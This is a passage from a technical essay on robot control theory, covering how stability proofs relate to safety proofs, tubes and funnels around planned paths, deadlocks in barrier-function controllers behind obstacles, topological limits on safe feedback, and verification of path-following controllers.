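The second assumption excludes borderline cases. For dx/dt = −x with starting states within 0.1 of zero and D = 0.2, motions can approach 0.2 but never reach it. If the unsafe set begins exactly at 0.2, the system is robustly safe, but there is no gap between Ω and the unsafe set. Liu doesn't need the gap to prove stability, but needs it later to construct a barrier function.

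Under these assumptions, Ω is asymptotically stable for all disturbances up to D′, where D′ can be any bound smaller than D.

The proof uses the difference between D and D′ as spare steering. Suppose that a motion with disturbances up to D′ goes from a state P to a state Q in time T. If r is small enough, disturbances up to D can then take the system from any state within r of P to any state within r of Q in the same time. To construct the new motion, add to the old one a correction that changes steadily from the required offset at P to the required offset at Q. Each offset is at most r, so the correction changes the velocity by at most 2r/T. The shift in position changes f by at most Lr. The new motion is therefore possible if

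2r/T + Lr + D′ < D.

Suppose that a motion with disturbances up to D′ starts outside Ω, less than r away, and is still outside after one second. Some reachable state lies within r of its starting point. By the steering argument with T = 1 second, a disturbance no larger than D could take the system from that reachable state to the motion's state after one second. That state would then be reachable, which is a contradiction because Ω contains every reachable state. The motion must therefore be in Ω after one second, and the same argument applies at every later time. A similar argument over shorter times shows that the motion can't stray far during the first second.

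The distance r may be small. If D exceeds D′ by 1 centimetre per second and L is 1 per second, the argument covers only motions that start within about 3 millimetres of Ω.

Liu also shows why D′ has to be smaller than D. Take dx/dt = −x + x² with starting states within 0.1 of zero and D = 0.25. Under a constant push of 0.25, the rate of change is (x − 0.5)², so x creeps up towards 0.5 without reaching it. From just above 0.5, the same push sends x to infinity, so Ω is not stable against disturbances of that size. With a push of 0.24, the rate is zero at 0.4 and 0.6 and negative in between, so a motion that starts just above 0.5 falls back. (Liu gives Ω as the interval from −0.25 to 0.25. By the equation it runs from about −0.21 to 0.5, but the conclusion is the same.)

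Suppose the corridor robot starts within 1 metre of the centre line and disturbances are at most 1 metre per second. Ω is then the interval from about −1.32 to 1.32 metres. This interval is asymptotically stable, although the centre line is not.

The argument that disturbances make stability necessary is therefore partly right. If a system has to stay safe under disturbances like Liu's, something must pull it back when it strays. But it only has to return to a region, not to a particular point or path.

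Liu's disturbances can act directly on every state variable, including position, whereas a real push often acts only on acceleration. Suppose a parked robot's brakes hold it still against any force below some threshold. It stays safe under all such forces, but if someone lifts it and sets it down a centimetre away, it does not return. The region it occupies is stable but not asymptotically stable. The theorem does not cover this robot, because forces do not change its position directly and this kind of friction violates the assumption about L.

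## Turning a stability proof into a safety proof

A proof of asymptotic stability shows that the robot's error approaches zero over time. To rule out a collision, an engineer must also bound the error at every moment, including the first few seconds, and check that the robot would not touch an obstacle in any state within that bound. The simple path follower's error never grows, so its initial error serves as the bound.

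### Level sets that miss the obstacles

In other systems, a Lyapunov function V can supply the bound. Since V never increases, the sublevel set where V is at most c is forward invariant. If this set overlaps no obstacle, the stability proof is also a safety proof for every motion that starts in it. Sasaki, in *Lyapunov‒Barrier Duality*, argues that Lyapunov himself thought in these terms, with V describing a family of nested regions and motions passing from the larger ones to the smaller.

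The damped follower that swung past its path obeys e″ + 2ζe′ + e = 0, with ζ = 0.2, and a wall stands 0.8 metres to the right of the path. The function V = (e′² + e²)/2 never rises, so a robot that starts with V at most c stays in the region where V is at most c. On a plot of sideways speed against error, in metres and seconds, that region is a disc of radius √(2c). The disc stays clear of the wall if its radius is below 0.8, so c must be below 0.32. The proof therefore covers a robot that starts at rest less than 0.8 metres from the path, or on the path with a sideways speed below 0.8 metres per second.

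This proves safety, but conservatively. With ζ = 0.2, each swing reaches only 53 per cent as far as the one before, so a robot that starts at rest on the far side of the path from the wall is in fact safe up to 1.5 metres from the path.

Choosing a better V would not help much, because engineers usually look for a quadratic V, which has the same value at opposite states. A level set that contains a robot at rest 1.5 metres to the left of the path also contains one at rest 1.5 metres to the right, on the far side of the wall. So no quadratic V can prove safety for a robot that starts at rest more than 0.8 metres from the path.

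A small region may be enough if it moves with the robot. In Li, Arslan and Atanasov's *Fast and Safe Path-Following Control using a State-Dependent Directional Metric*, the robot converges to a virtual point that travels along the path. From the robot's current position and velocity, the controller computes an ellipse that the robot would not leave if the point stopped now, and compares the ellipse's size with the distance to nearby obstacles. The point slows down as the margin between them shrinks. The controller weights distance by direction, so a wall beside the robot slows it less than an obstacle ahead. The safety guarantee applies to robots with linear dynamics.

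### What barrier functions relax

Another way to cover more starting states is to change both V and the controller. A barrier Lyapunov function is a Lyapunov function that rises to infinity at the edge of the permitted region. If the robot must stay within b metres of its path on either side, one such function is

B = ½ ln(b²/(b² − e²)) + e′²/2.

It is zero when the robot is on the path with no sideways speed, and infinite when the error reaches b. If B never rises it stays finite, so the robot never reaches the limit. The steering law

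e″ = −e/(b² − e²) − 2ζe′

achieves this, because it makes B change at the rate −2ζe′². With b = 0.8, the proof covers every start between the limits, at any sideways speed.

The drawback is that the pull towards the path grows without bound as the error approaches the limit. It is 0.83 metres per second squared at an error of 0.4 metres and about 50 at 0.79 metres. With negligible damping, a robot that starts on the path with a sideways speed of 2 metres per second would come within 8 millimetres of the limit and need a pull of about seven times gravity, which no ordinary wheeled robot can produce.

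Ames and colleagues object to both kinds of proof. They call the level-set argument "overly restrictive" because a V that never rises makes every smaller level set forward invariant too. Safety requires only the outermost one to be forward invariant. If V must not rise, a robot at rest 20 centimetres from its path may never again be more than 20 centimetres away, even though the wall is 80 centimetres from the path. If a designer used this rule to choose commands, the robot could not move half a metre aside to let someone pass.

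A barrier function drops this requirement. With h = 0.32 − V and α(h) = h per second, the barrier condition becomes

dV/dt ≤ 0.32 − V.

At 20 centimetres from the path, where V is 0.02, V may rise at up to 0.30 per second. When V reaches 0.32, it must not rise.

The barrier also does not have to come from a Lyapunov function. The braking barrier h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the wall, treats the two sides of the path differently. It allows a robot to be at rest 1.5 or even 15 metres from the path on the side away from the wall, as long as the controller brakes when the condition requires it. But this barrier gives no information about convergence, and, as Sasaki points out, the designer has to supply the safe set.

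### A tube around the path

In these examples V never rises because the model has no disturbances. With wind or slipping wheels, the error can grow when the robot is close to its path, and the bound has to allow for that. Add a disturbance d, in metres per second, to the simple follower:

de/dt = −ke + d,

with k = 0.5 per second and d never larger than 0.1 in either direction. When the error is 0.2 metres, the correction is 0.1 metres per second, enough to cancel the worst disturbance. By Nagumo's condition, an error within 0.2 metres stays within 0.2 metres. The robot therefore stays in a tube around its path, whose half-width is the largest disturbance divided by k.

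The safety proof covers only robots that start inside the tube. A robot that starts outside still converges towards the tube. If it starts half a metre from the path, its error is at most 24 centimetres after four seconds.

The second step is to check the tube against the obstacles. Suppose the robot fits in a circle 0.4 metres across. The planner enlarges every obstacle by 0.2 metres for the tube and another 0.2 metres for the robot's radius, then plans a path for a single point through the remaining space. Any path outside the enlarged obstacles keeps the whole robot clear of the real ones. Two obstacles must be more than 0.8 metres apart for a path to fit between them. Doubling k would halve the tube's width and reduce the required gap to 0.6 metres, though delay limits how large k can be.

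With an enlargement of 0.4 metres, the planner would still accept the path in the second collision example, because that path cleared the obstacle by half a metre. A robot that stayed in the tube would pass the obstacle with at least 10 centimetres to spare, but the robot that crashed had started far outside the tube.

A circle can be a poor fit for a long body. *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (2026) draws a disc around a four-legged robot, which adds about 5 centimetres lengthways and 35 centimetres sideways. The robot therefore needs wider gaps than its body alone would require.

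Many planners enlarge obstacles by a margin chosen from experience or measured in tests. *Real-Time Kinodynamic Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2026) plans for simulated quadrotors (four-rotor drones) with a body radius of 6.1 centimetres, and keeps a ball of radius 20 centimetres clear around each planned position. The largest tracking error was 5.0 centimetres, which left 8.9 centimetres to spare. This is good evidence for similar flights, but the tube's proof covers every disturbance up to a stated size, including ones that no test produced.

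### Funnels for an aeroplane among poles

A tube of constant width suits a robot that drives steadily along a line. An aircraft in a sharp turn may be much more sensitive to wind at one moment than at another. A funnel is a tube whose size and shape can change along a planned trajectory. Majumdar and Tedrake (2016), in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, describe it as the states where V(t, x) ≤ ρ(t), where x is the deviation from the plan at time t. The robot can't leave the funnel if

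dV/dt < dρ/dt wherever V = ρ.

V may therefore rise, as long as it rises more slowly than ρ at the edge.

Suppose the follower enters a windy stretch where the disturbance d can reach 0.3 metres per second. A funnel that starts 20 centimetres wide on each side must widen to about 36 centimetres after one second. A funnel covers only a limited time, so the closed loop doesn't have to be stable. If it is unstable, the funnel widens, and the planner can allow for the extra width.

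Majumdar and Tedrake compute a library of funnels in advance because computing one takes about an hour, which is too long to do in flight. In flight, the planner searches the library for a funnel whose inlet contains the robot's current state, shifts it into position and checks that it misses every reported obstacle. If no funnel qualifies, the planner switches to a failsafe manoeuvre.

The width of a funnel can change which route looks safest. In one simulation, a vehicle can pass between two obstacles or swerve around both. Swerving keeps the planned trajectory farther from the obstacles, but uncertainty affects that route more, and it could end in a collision. The straight route through the gap is provably safe.

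They tested the method on a 77-gram model aeroplane with a 44-centimetre wingspan. First they flew one manoeuvre 30 times from different states in the funnel's inlet, and the aeroplane stayed inside the funnel every time. They then built a library of 40 manoeuvres and set up 15 obstacle courses using poles and a hoop. The planner received the obstacles' positions only after the aeroplane had left the launcher. About 35 per cent of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the wingspan.

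The aeroplane got through 14 of the 15 courses and clipped a pole near the end of the other. On that course the planner had chosen an aggressive manoeuvre in which the controls reached their limits. The team had left those limits out of the calculation to save computing time, so the funnel was not entirely valid for the real aeroplane. The count excludes a few bad launches, for example when the aeroplane touched the operator's hand. In those launches it started outside most or all of the inlets, the failsafe switched off the motor, and the team repeated the launch.

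Longer flights need a sequence of funnels, each ending inside the inlet of the next. Jaffar (2026), in *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, builds this requirement into the calculation. Every funnel's inlet must contain a standard set of starting states, and its outlet must lie within a smaller standard set, so one funnel can follow another without a further check if their planned trajectories meet. Jaffar's certificates apply to a polynomial approximation of the robot's dynamics. A test of 39,000 points on the edge of each funnel found no violation under the true equations, which is reassuring, but the test did not cover the points in between.

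For robot arms, *Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* (Wullt, Verginis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the obstacles instead. A neural network estimates how far the joint angles can change before the arm hits something. This gives a collision-free region around the planned motion, and the controller must keep the arm inside it.

### One bound for every path

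Each funnel covers only one manoeuvre, whereas *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to compute a single bound for every path that a given planner can produce. A longer paper, also called *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021), describes the method as a game of pursuit. The planner uses a simple model, such as a point that can change its velocity instantly, and a more realistic model of the robot follows that point. The calculation assumes that the point and the wind move in whatever way most widens the gap between the point and the robot, while the robot moves in whatever way best limits it. The largest gap that can occur under these assumptions is the tracking error bound, and the solution also provides the controller that keeps the robot within it.

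A real planner's path is not designed to maximise the tracking error, so the error is usually smaller than the bound. In a simulation of a car with random disturbances, the bound was 0.065 and the error stayed below 0.05 (no units are given). For a simulated quadrotor, the bound was 0.9 metres, and the error stayed below it even when the wind always blew in the worst direction. Enlarging obstacles by 0.9 metres is a lot for a slow indoor drone and would close many doorways.

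The calculation is also slow. It took about 23 hours for the car, whose state has five numbers, and Chen, Herbert and colleagues describe this as the limit of what the method can handle.

The gap between the robot and the planned point has a finite bound only if the robot can keep up. If the planned point can move at 0.5 metres per second and the robot at only 0.4, the gap can grow by 10 centimetres every second. In that case, FaSTrack gives a bound that grows with time, which is useful only for short plans.

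In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) use neural networks for both the controller and the function V. They train V to decrease wherever it is at least 1, for every planner command and every permitted disturbance, so that the region where V is at most 1 becomes the bound. A solver then searches for counterexamples, and training continues with any it finds. If none remain, the bound holds within the range of states searched, up to the solver's numerical precision. The published algorithm also returns its latest candidate if it runs out of iterations first, so a user has to check how the search ended.

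### Tubes from contraction

Contraction theory compares motions with one another instead of with a fixed path. As *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) explains, it applies Lyapunov's conditions to the distance between two neighbouring motions. If any two motions of the undisturbed closed loop approach each other at a rate λ, and a disturbance can push the robot off course at a speed of at most D, then a robot that starts on a trajectory the undisturbed loop could follow exactly stays within D/λ of it. With λ = 0.5 per second and D = 0.1 metres per second, D/λ is 20 centimetres, which gives the same tube as for the path follower. When a system has several state variables, the distance usually has to weight some directions more than others, and converting it back to metres can widen the tube.

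A valid tube can still be useless if it is too wide to fit between the obstacles, as *Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2020) illustrates. The paper adds adaptive control, which estimates the disturbance during the motion and cancels much of it. If the follower could cancel all but 0.02 metres per second of the disturbance, its tube would shrink from 20 centimetres to 4.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) verifies contraction for a neural controller of a quadrotor with ten state variables. The proof covers a whole region of states, with speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis and tilts up to 22.5 degrees. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) replaces the worst-case guarantee with one at a 95 per cent confidence level. In its simulations of a small vertical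 take-off aircraft, every trajectory stayed in the tube and avoided the obstacles. A robot that makes thousands of trips would need a much higher level, because 95 per cent allows many failures.

If the obstacles move, a tube can become unsafe after the planner has chosen it. The method in *Real-Time Spatiotemporal Tubes for Dynamic Unsafe Sets* (2025) therefore computes the tube while the robot is moving. In a hardware test, a robot drove around two moving obstacles.

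### How the guarantee fails

The first condition, that the robot starts inside its tube, is the easiest to break. FaSTrack avoids this by placing the planned point close enough to the robot at the start. A system that receives its path from elsewhere has to check that distance before relying on the proof.

A disturbance larger than the assumed one widens the tube. If d reaches 0.15 metres per second, the follower's error can grow to 30 centimetres, but the planner has allowed for only 20. A one-second gust at 0.15 raises the error only from 20 centimetres to about 24. Majumdar and Tedrake's planning algorithm checks every cycle whether the robot is still in its funnel and, if not, looks for a new one.

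Saturated actuators can remove the bound. Suppose the follower can't correct its position faster than 0.15 metres per second. This limit makes no difference for disturbances of up to 0.1 metres per second. Under a steady disturbance of 0.2 metres per second, a follower without the limit would settle 40 centimetres from its path, but the limited one drifts away at 5 centimetres per second for as long as the disturbance lasts.

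A path may turn too sharply for the robot to follow. A robot with a minimum turning radius of 2 metres that rounds a right-angled corner in one tight turn is 59 centimetres off the path halfway round, even with no disturbance. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, treat this as a contract between two programs. The planner must supply only paths that are safe and that the vehicle can follow within a stated margin, and the follower must stay within that margin on every such path. They give a computer-checked proof that a simplified vehicle can always reach a suitable waypoint. In their model the vehicle steers instantly and the ground is flat, and they report that the model needs more work to match the real vehicle.

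A robot can also be wrong about where it is, in which case the tube surrounds the wrong place. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), a four-legged robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18 per cent, an error of up to 1.8 metres after 10 metres. With this drift and an added bias, a standard barrier function steered the robot into obstacles. The paper's version adds a margin that grows with the expected error.

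*SANDO* (2026) presents a planner for drones among unknown moving obstacles. Its safety theorem assumes perfect tracking and a limited estimation error, but neither assumption held exactly on the real drone. The assumed error limit was 0.3 metres, while the measured error was about 0.30 metres, and 0.43 for a walking person. All twelve flights avoided collision, which the paper attributes to its safety margins and continual replanning rather than to the theorem.

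The obstacle may also be larger than the planner assumed. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), a quadrotor had to fly quickly past an obstacle of uncertain size. With a standard barrier function, it collided in all twenty trials because the set the function kept invariant was not the true safe set. The proposed method surrounds a recovery manoeuvre with a tube and switches to the manoeuvre as planned, or earlier if the quadrotor reaches the tube's edge. It avoided collision in every trial, including seven in which the quadrotor reached the edge before the planned switch.

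## When reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles conflict

With a tube or a funnel, the planner finds a path around the obstacles and the controller only has to keep the robot close to it. In other designs, the controller must both drive the robot to a goal and keep it out of the unsafe set. Each task has its own certificate, and at some states the two certificates require opposite commands.

### Two inequalities in one program

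A control barrier function h identifies the commands that keep the robot in its safe set. Its counterpart for reaching the goal is a control Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. At every state other than the goal, at least one available command makes V fall at a required rate.

The standard combined controller chooses its command u afresh at each instant by solving a small optimisation problem. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, credit the design to a 2014 paper on adaptive cruise control by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada. The controller minimises |u|² + pw² subject to

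dV/dt ≤ −γ(V) + w,

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Like α, the function γ is zero at zero and increasing. The number w is a slack variable, optimized along with u. With w = 0, V has to fall at the full required rate. A positive w lets V fall more slowly, or even rise, but increases the objective by an amount set by the penalty p. Progress towards the goal is therefore a soft constraint, while the barrier condition, which has no slack, is a hard one. The objective is quadratic and both inequalities are linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

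### A trap behind a pillar

Take a robot whose velocity (u₁, u₂) the controller sets directly, with distances in metres. The goal is at the origin, and a round pillar of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). Reis and colleagues use the functions

V = 3x² + y²/2,

h = ½(x² + (y − 3)² − 1.5²),

with γ(V) = V and α(h) = h per second, and p = 5.

Suppose the robot starts at (0, 6), directly behind the pillar as seen from the goal. The first inequality alone would send it towards the goal at about 3 metres per second. The barrier condition limits it to about 1.1 metres per second, and this limit shrinks as the robot gets closer to the pillar.

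At (0, 4.5), on the pillar's edge, V is 10.125. Without slack, the first inequality becomes u₂ ≤ −2.25, so the robot would have to drive into the pillar at 2.25 metres per second or more. The second becomes u₂ ≥ 0, so no command satisfies both. Moving sideways doesn't help, because V has no sideways slope there. The solution that minimises the objective is u = 0 with w = 10.125, and the robot stops.

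If someone pushes it 10 centimetres along the edge, V rises by 0.015, so the controller steers it back to where V is lower. The point is a local minimum of V along the edge:

| Point on the pillar's edge | V = 3x² + y²/2 | V = x²/2 + y²/2 |
|--|--|--|
| (0, 4.5), far side | 10.13 | 10.13 |
| (±1.37, 3.6) | 12.15 | 7.43 |
| (0, 1.5), side nearest the goal | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The robot can get around the pillar only if V first rises to 12.15, and nothing in the program makes it rise. Robots that start well off to one side also get trapped. In Reis and colleagues' simulation, a robot starting at (4, 4) never reached the goal.

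Their general test compares curvatures. At a stopping point on the edge, the slope of V is some multiple c of the slope of h. The point is asymptotically stable if the second derivative of V along the edge direction exceeds c times that of h. Here c is 3, and the test is 6 > 3 × 1. (The printed theorem requires this in every direction, which their own example does not satisfy, but their proof uses only directions along the edge.)

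With the circular function V = x²/2 + y²/2, the comparison is 1 against 3 and the test fails. V falls all the way round from the far side of the pillar to the near side (last column of the table). A robot that starts exactly on the line behind the pillar still gets stuck, but one that reaches the edge a millimetre off that line slides sideways at about 10 centimetres per second and speeds up. With the original V, the same robot would move back towards the trap at about 15 centimetres per second. In practice, sensor noise would free a robot using the circular V.

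Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, simulated a similar case with a circular V. All their robots reached the goal except one, which stopped at the edge of the obstacle, on the side facing directly away from the goal. The paper also proves that this stopping point exists for every positive penalty p. Raising p can't help, because the barrier condition rules out every command that would reduce the slack.

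The circular V works because the pillar is round. If a long flat wall blocks the robot's way, the point on the wall closest to the goal is the one directly opposite it, and robots that start in a wide area slide to that point and stop.

Slack can also stop a robot in open space if the system drifts without control input. Tan and Dimarogonas give the example dx/dt = x + u, whose uncontrolled state drifts away from the goal. With V equal to half the squared distance, the robot can stop as far as √(2/p) from the goal, which is 1.4 for p = 1 and 0.14 for p = 100. Their revised program starts from a separate goal-seeking controller and corrects it only where necessary. This removes all unwanted stopping points except those at the edge, where some can remain.

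### A rope around the pillar

A better V cannot remove the last exceptional starting points when the obstacle is free-standing, because no smooth feedback can steer the robot around it to the goal from every starting point.

To see why, imagine a closed loop of rope on the floor around the pillar, with a robot starting from every point on it and every robot using the same controller. Suppose they all reach the goal without touching the pillar. Under a smooth controller, robots that start close enough together stay close for any fixed length of time, so the rope formed by their positions may stretch and bend, but it never breaks or passes through the pillar. Because the goal is asymptotically stable, the whole rope eventually lies within a few centimetres of it and is too small to go round the pillar. But a loop on a flat floor can't come off a pillar without breaking or passing through it,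 so at least one robot on every such rope must hit the pillar or fail to reach the goal. For a drone and a bounded obstacle in the air, the same argument works with a closed balloon in place of the rope.

*Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) attributes the result to Braun and Kellett and uses it to explain why smooth safe controllers keep producing unwanted equilibria at the edges of obstacles. *Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) states the more general fact behind it, that a region of attraction has the same kinds of holes as the set that attracts. A single point has no holes, so its region of attraction cannot be the whole floor around a pillar, which has one.

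This limit is milder than the trap at (0, 4.5). It means that some starts must fail, but with the circular V, only those on one line do. The trap catches a whole region of starts, which topology doesn't require.

### Motions that a robot cannot make

Other limits come from how the robot can move. In 1983 Roger Brockett published a test for whether continuous feedback can make a point asymptotically stable. The test depends on which small velocities the system can produce. Kvalheim and Koditschek extend the test from points to sets and from stability to safety.

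Take a two-wheeled robot with forward speed u and turning rate v:

dx/dt = u cos θ, dy/dt = u sin θ, dθ/dt = v.

A robot with ordinary wheels can drive and turn, but no command makes it slip sideways, even at 1 millimetre per second. Suppose that a continuous controller moves the robot inward from every point on the edge of some bounded region of states. If we subtract a small enough sideways slip from the robot's motion, the result still points inward all round the edge. By a theorem of Poincaré and Hopf, the result must then be zero somewhere inside, provided that a number called the region's Euler characteristic is not zero. At that point, the robot's own velocity would equal the slip, which is impossible, so no such controller exists for such a region.

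For a connected region of floor, the Euler characteristic is one minus the number of holes. If the robot may face in any direction, each position has a circle of possible headings. The Euler characteristic of the whole region of states is then always zero, so the test gives no information.

Kvalheim and Koditschek give an example in which the robot's heading is restricted. A robot films an experiment at the origin with a camera that has a 180-degree view. It must never face away from the experiment, come too close, go out of range, or hit any of n obstacles. The set of states that satisfy these constraints has Euler characteristic −n, so with even one obstacle, no continuous controller based only on the current state can keep the robot within them.

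In the theorem, a robot that starts on the edge of the safe region counts as safe only if it moves into the interior at once. A robot parked on the edge would still be safe in the ordinary sense, though it might not film anything useful.

De Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, derive conditions of this type for barrier functions, with a simpler proof. They treat three cases, all for a bounded safe set with a nonzero Euler characteristic and a continuous closed loop:

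- If the barrier condition holds only inside the safe set, the system must be able to match, at some state in the set, every continuous velocity field that nowhere points inward at the edge.
- If it also holds just outside the set, the system must be able to match every sufficiently small field, at some state in or near the set.
- If it holds in the set as a strict inequality, the system must be able to match every sufficiently small field at some state in the set.

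The first case allows parking, but the second does not, because the barrier condition makes h rise outside the safe set. A satellite that can turn about only two of its three axes fails the conditions in the second and third cases, because no command turns it slowly about the third axis.

One example shows that a control barrier function can exist even when no continuous controller satisfies its condition. The system is dx/dt = x + u in the plane, where u is a vector of length 1, and the safe set is the disc of radius 1. Some choice of u satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the disc, but on the rim the only such choice points at the centre. A continuous controller that points at the centre everywhere on the rim must be zero somewhere inside the disc, which is impossible here because u always has length 1.

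These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If a system fails them, the designer need not search for a safe controller because none exists, but a system that meets them may still not have one.

### When one command can serve both aims

Even without a free-standing obstacle, safety and stability can each be possible while the combination is not. Mestres and Cortés give the example

dx/dt = −xu, dy/dt = −yu,

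where the command u is a single number. A positive u moves the state straight towards the origin, a negative u moves it straight away, and u = 0 holds it still. The safe set is closed and bounded and contains the origin. Near the point (0, 5), its edge follows a circle of radius 1 centred at (−1, 5).

The controller u = 0 is safe because nothing moves, and u = 1 is stabilising because every state converges to the origin. But from (0, 5) the state can move only along the y-axis, which touches the circle at that point and lies outside it on both sides. Moving 10 centimetres towards the goal puts the state about 5 millimetres outside the safe set, so no controller can be both safe and stabilising from there. Unlike the obstruction from the pillar, this one remains even if the controller can switch abruptly or use memory, because the system has only one route to the goal.

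The positive results require V and h to be compatible, meaning that at every safe state some command satisfies both inequalities without relaxing either. Mestres and Cortés show that for a closed and bounded safe set, compatible functions exist whenever a sufficiently smooth controller can keep the system in the set and bring it to the goal from every starting state there. Requiring compatibility therefore doesn't exclude any task that such a controller can perform. For unbounded safe sets, their result needs either extra conditions or a looser barrier condition that lets h fall faster far from the origin.

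A strictly compatible pair satisfies both inequalities with some margin, except at the goal. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) prove in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* that one function, W, can then replace the pair. W is zero at the goal, and the safe set is exactly the set of states where W is at most 1. At every state except the goal, some command makes W decrease. The theorem covers closed and bounded safe sets and systems whose rates of change depend linearly on the command, with some technical conditions near the goal. A single command has to satisfy the inequalities for both V and h only at the edge of the safe set, since the inequality for V is enough in the interior.

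Their example of the construction is dx/dt = −x with the safe set from −2 to 1. The usual choice, V = x²/2, has the same value at x and −x, so none of its level sets matches this interval. The construction traces the motion through each state backward in time to the edge of the safe set, then divides V at the state by V at that edge point. The resulting function W is x² on the positive side and x²/4 on the negative side, so it equals 1 at both ends of the interval. A similar construction could help a path follower with a wall on only one side, where a symmetric V gives an overcautious bound. However, it requires knowing the closed loop's motions, which are usually hard to compute.

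The theorem also implies that if no single function can certify both properties, every choice of V and h must conflict somewhere on the edge. Tuning V and h therefore cannot produce a strictly compatible pair for the pillar.

### Ways out and their costs

One remedy is to let the command change abruptly as the robot's position changes. For example, the robot can pass the pillar on the left if x is at most zero and on the right otherwise. Paths starting on opposite sides of the dividing line then separate, so the earlier argument, which relies on continuity, no longer applies. But near that line, if the position measurement is off by a few centimetres and the error keeps changing sign, the robot may keep switching between left and right. Engineers call this chattering, and Kvalheim and Koditschek give it as a reason for preferring continuous control.

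The robot can reduce chattering by storing its choice of side and changing it only when it is, say, half a metre over the dividing line, so that a 5-centimetre error can't reverse the decision. But designers then have to verify every combination of position and stored choice, and show that the robot can't keep switching sides forever. The stored choice can also become a bad one if a person steps into the chosen gap.

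Commands that also depend on time can help a car or a two-wheeled robot that can't slip sideways, and Kvalheim and Koditschek list such time-varying control among the alternatives. It doesn't solve the pillar problem, however, because the rope argument also applies to a smooth time-varying controller, as long as the goal stays stable in the same way at all times.

A planner that computes a new path whenever the robot stops making progress combines a jump with memory, since the stored path records which side of the obstacle to pass. It can also handle flat walls and dead ends. But it needs a map and computing time, and the robot has to stay safe until the new path is ready. If two paths are nearly equal in length, the planner can switch back and forth between them, as can happen at the dividing line, unless it keeps the old path until the new one is clearly better.

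Designers can also reshape V. For this pillar, any function ax² + y²/2 with a below 1.5 removes the trap, but the limit on a depends on the obstacle. Reis and colleagues let the controller rotate V about the goal while the robot moves. They add a third inequality to keep the slopes of V and h from lining up near the obstacle, because a robot like this one can stop at the edge only where the slopes line up. In their simulations, the robots that had ended in the trap reached the goal.

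They prove that their program leaves no equilibria on the edge. Tan and Dimarogonas object that the paper only assumes that all three inequalities can hold at once. The rope argument also still applies, because V's angle is another variable that changes continuously. If the controller remains smooth, the robot must therefore fail in another way from some starting points, for example by circling forever.

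Reis and Aguiar accept this limit in later work and look for a V that leaves no *stable* equilibrium except the goal. They show how to compute one for linear systems and for robots that can move directly in every direction, when V and the barriers are quadratic. They also warn about a cruder remedy, which perturbs the program's inequalities to free a stuck robot. If the robot is stuck at the edge of the safe set, loosening the safety constraint can let it leave the set.

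Finally, the certificate can have creases. The shortest path from (0, 6) to the goal is about 6.8 metres round either side of the pillar, so the shortest distance to the goal has a crease along the line behind the pillar. In *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, Meng and Liu (2026) allow such functions and the abrupt commands that go with them, and obtain the certificate by solving a partial differential equation. Their method still assumes that some command serves both aims near the edge of the safe set, so it doesn't apply to cases like the system confined to a single line.

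### Whether a stuck robot is safe

A robot stuck behind the pillar is safe by the definition used so far, even though it has failed to reach its goal. Tan and Dimarogonas make the same distinction for a spacecraft that has to dock. The spacecraft stays safe by avoiding a collision, but its mission fails if it doesn't control its orientation precisely.

The trap leaves the robot with no margin. The robot stops exactly where h = 0, so a position error of 2 centimetres towards the obstacle means contact. Reis and Aguiar describe such deadlocks as close to failure and note that they lead designers to use very conservative safety margins.

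A car halted in traffic is a harder case. Suppose a driverless car stops behind a cone in a motorway lane and its controller finds no way round. If the unsafe set contains only contact with the cone, the car counts as safe while it stays there. But a driver approaching from behind at 30 metres per second, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the halted car until the driver is 100 metres away, the two cars collide at about 15 metres per second.

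The two Ford crashes of 2024 showed that stopping can be dangerous. A parked robot was safe in the earlier examples because walls don't move, but a stopped car can be hit from behind. If the unsafe set includes such collisions, the car can satisfy every constraint and still be unable to avoid a crash, like the robot that was too close to the wall to brake.

"The car eventually moves on" is a liveness property, but "the car leaves the lane within ten seconds" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because it has a deadline. To guarantee the deadline, the designer has to remove from the safe set every state from which the car could get stuck in the lane for more than ten seconds, even if the road ahead is still clear in that state.

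## Verifying a controller for both properties

A designer who wants a robot to follow its path and avoid obstacles has to establish two claims, which need different evidence. For a path follower, they compare as follows:

| | Stability claim | Safety claim |
|--|--|--|
| What it asserts | Every motion that starts close enough to the path stays close and converges to it | No motion that starts in a permitted state ever touches an obstacle |
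| What the model has to include | The path, the robot's motion and the controller | The same, plus the obstacles, how they can move, and where the robot may start |
| What certifies it | A Lyapunov function that decreases along every motion | A forward invariant set that contains every permitted start and no obstacle |
| A counterexample | A motion that starts near the path and drifts away or never settles | One moment of contact |

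A recording of a test drive can disprove the safety claim but not the convergence claim, as with other safety and liveness properties. No number of recordings can prove either claim for every starting state, so engineers also use proofs that a computer can check.

### A ground robot in a theorem prover

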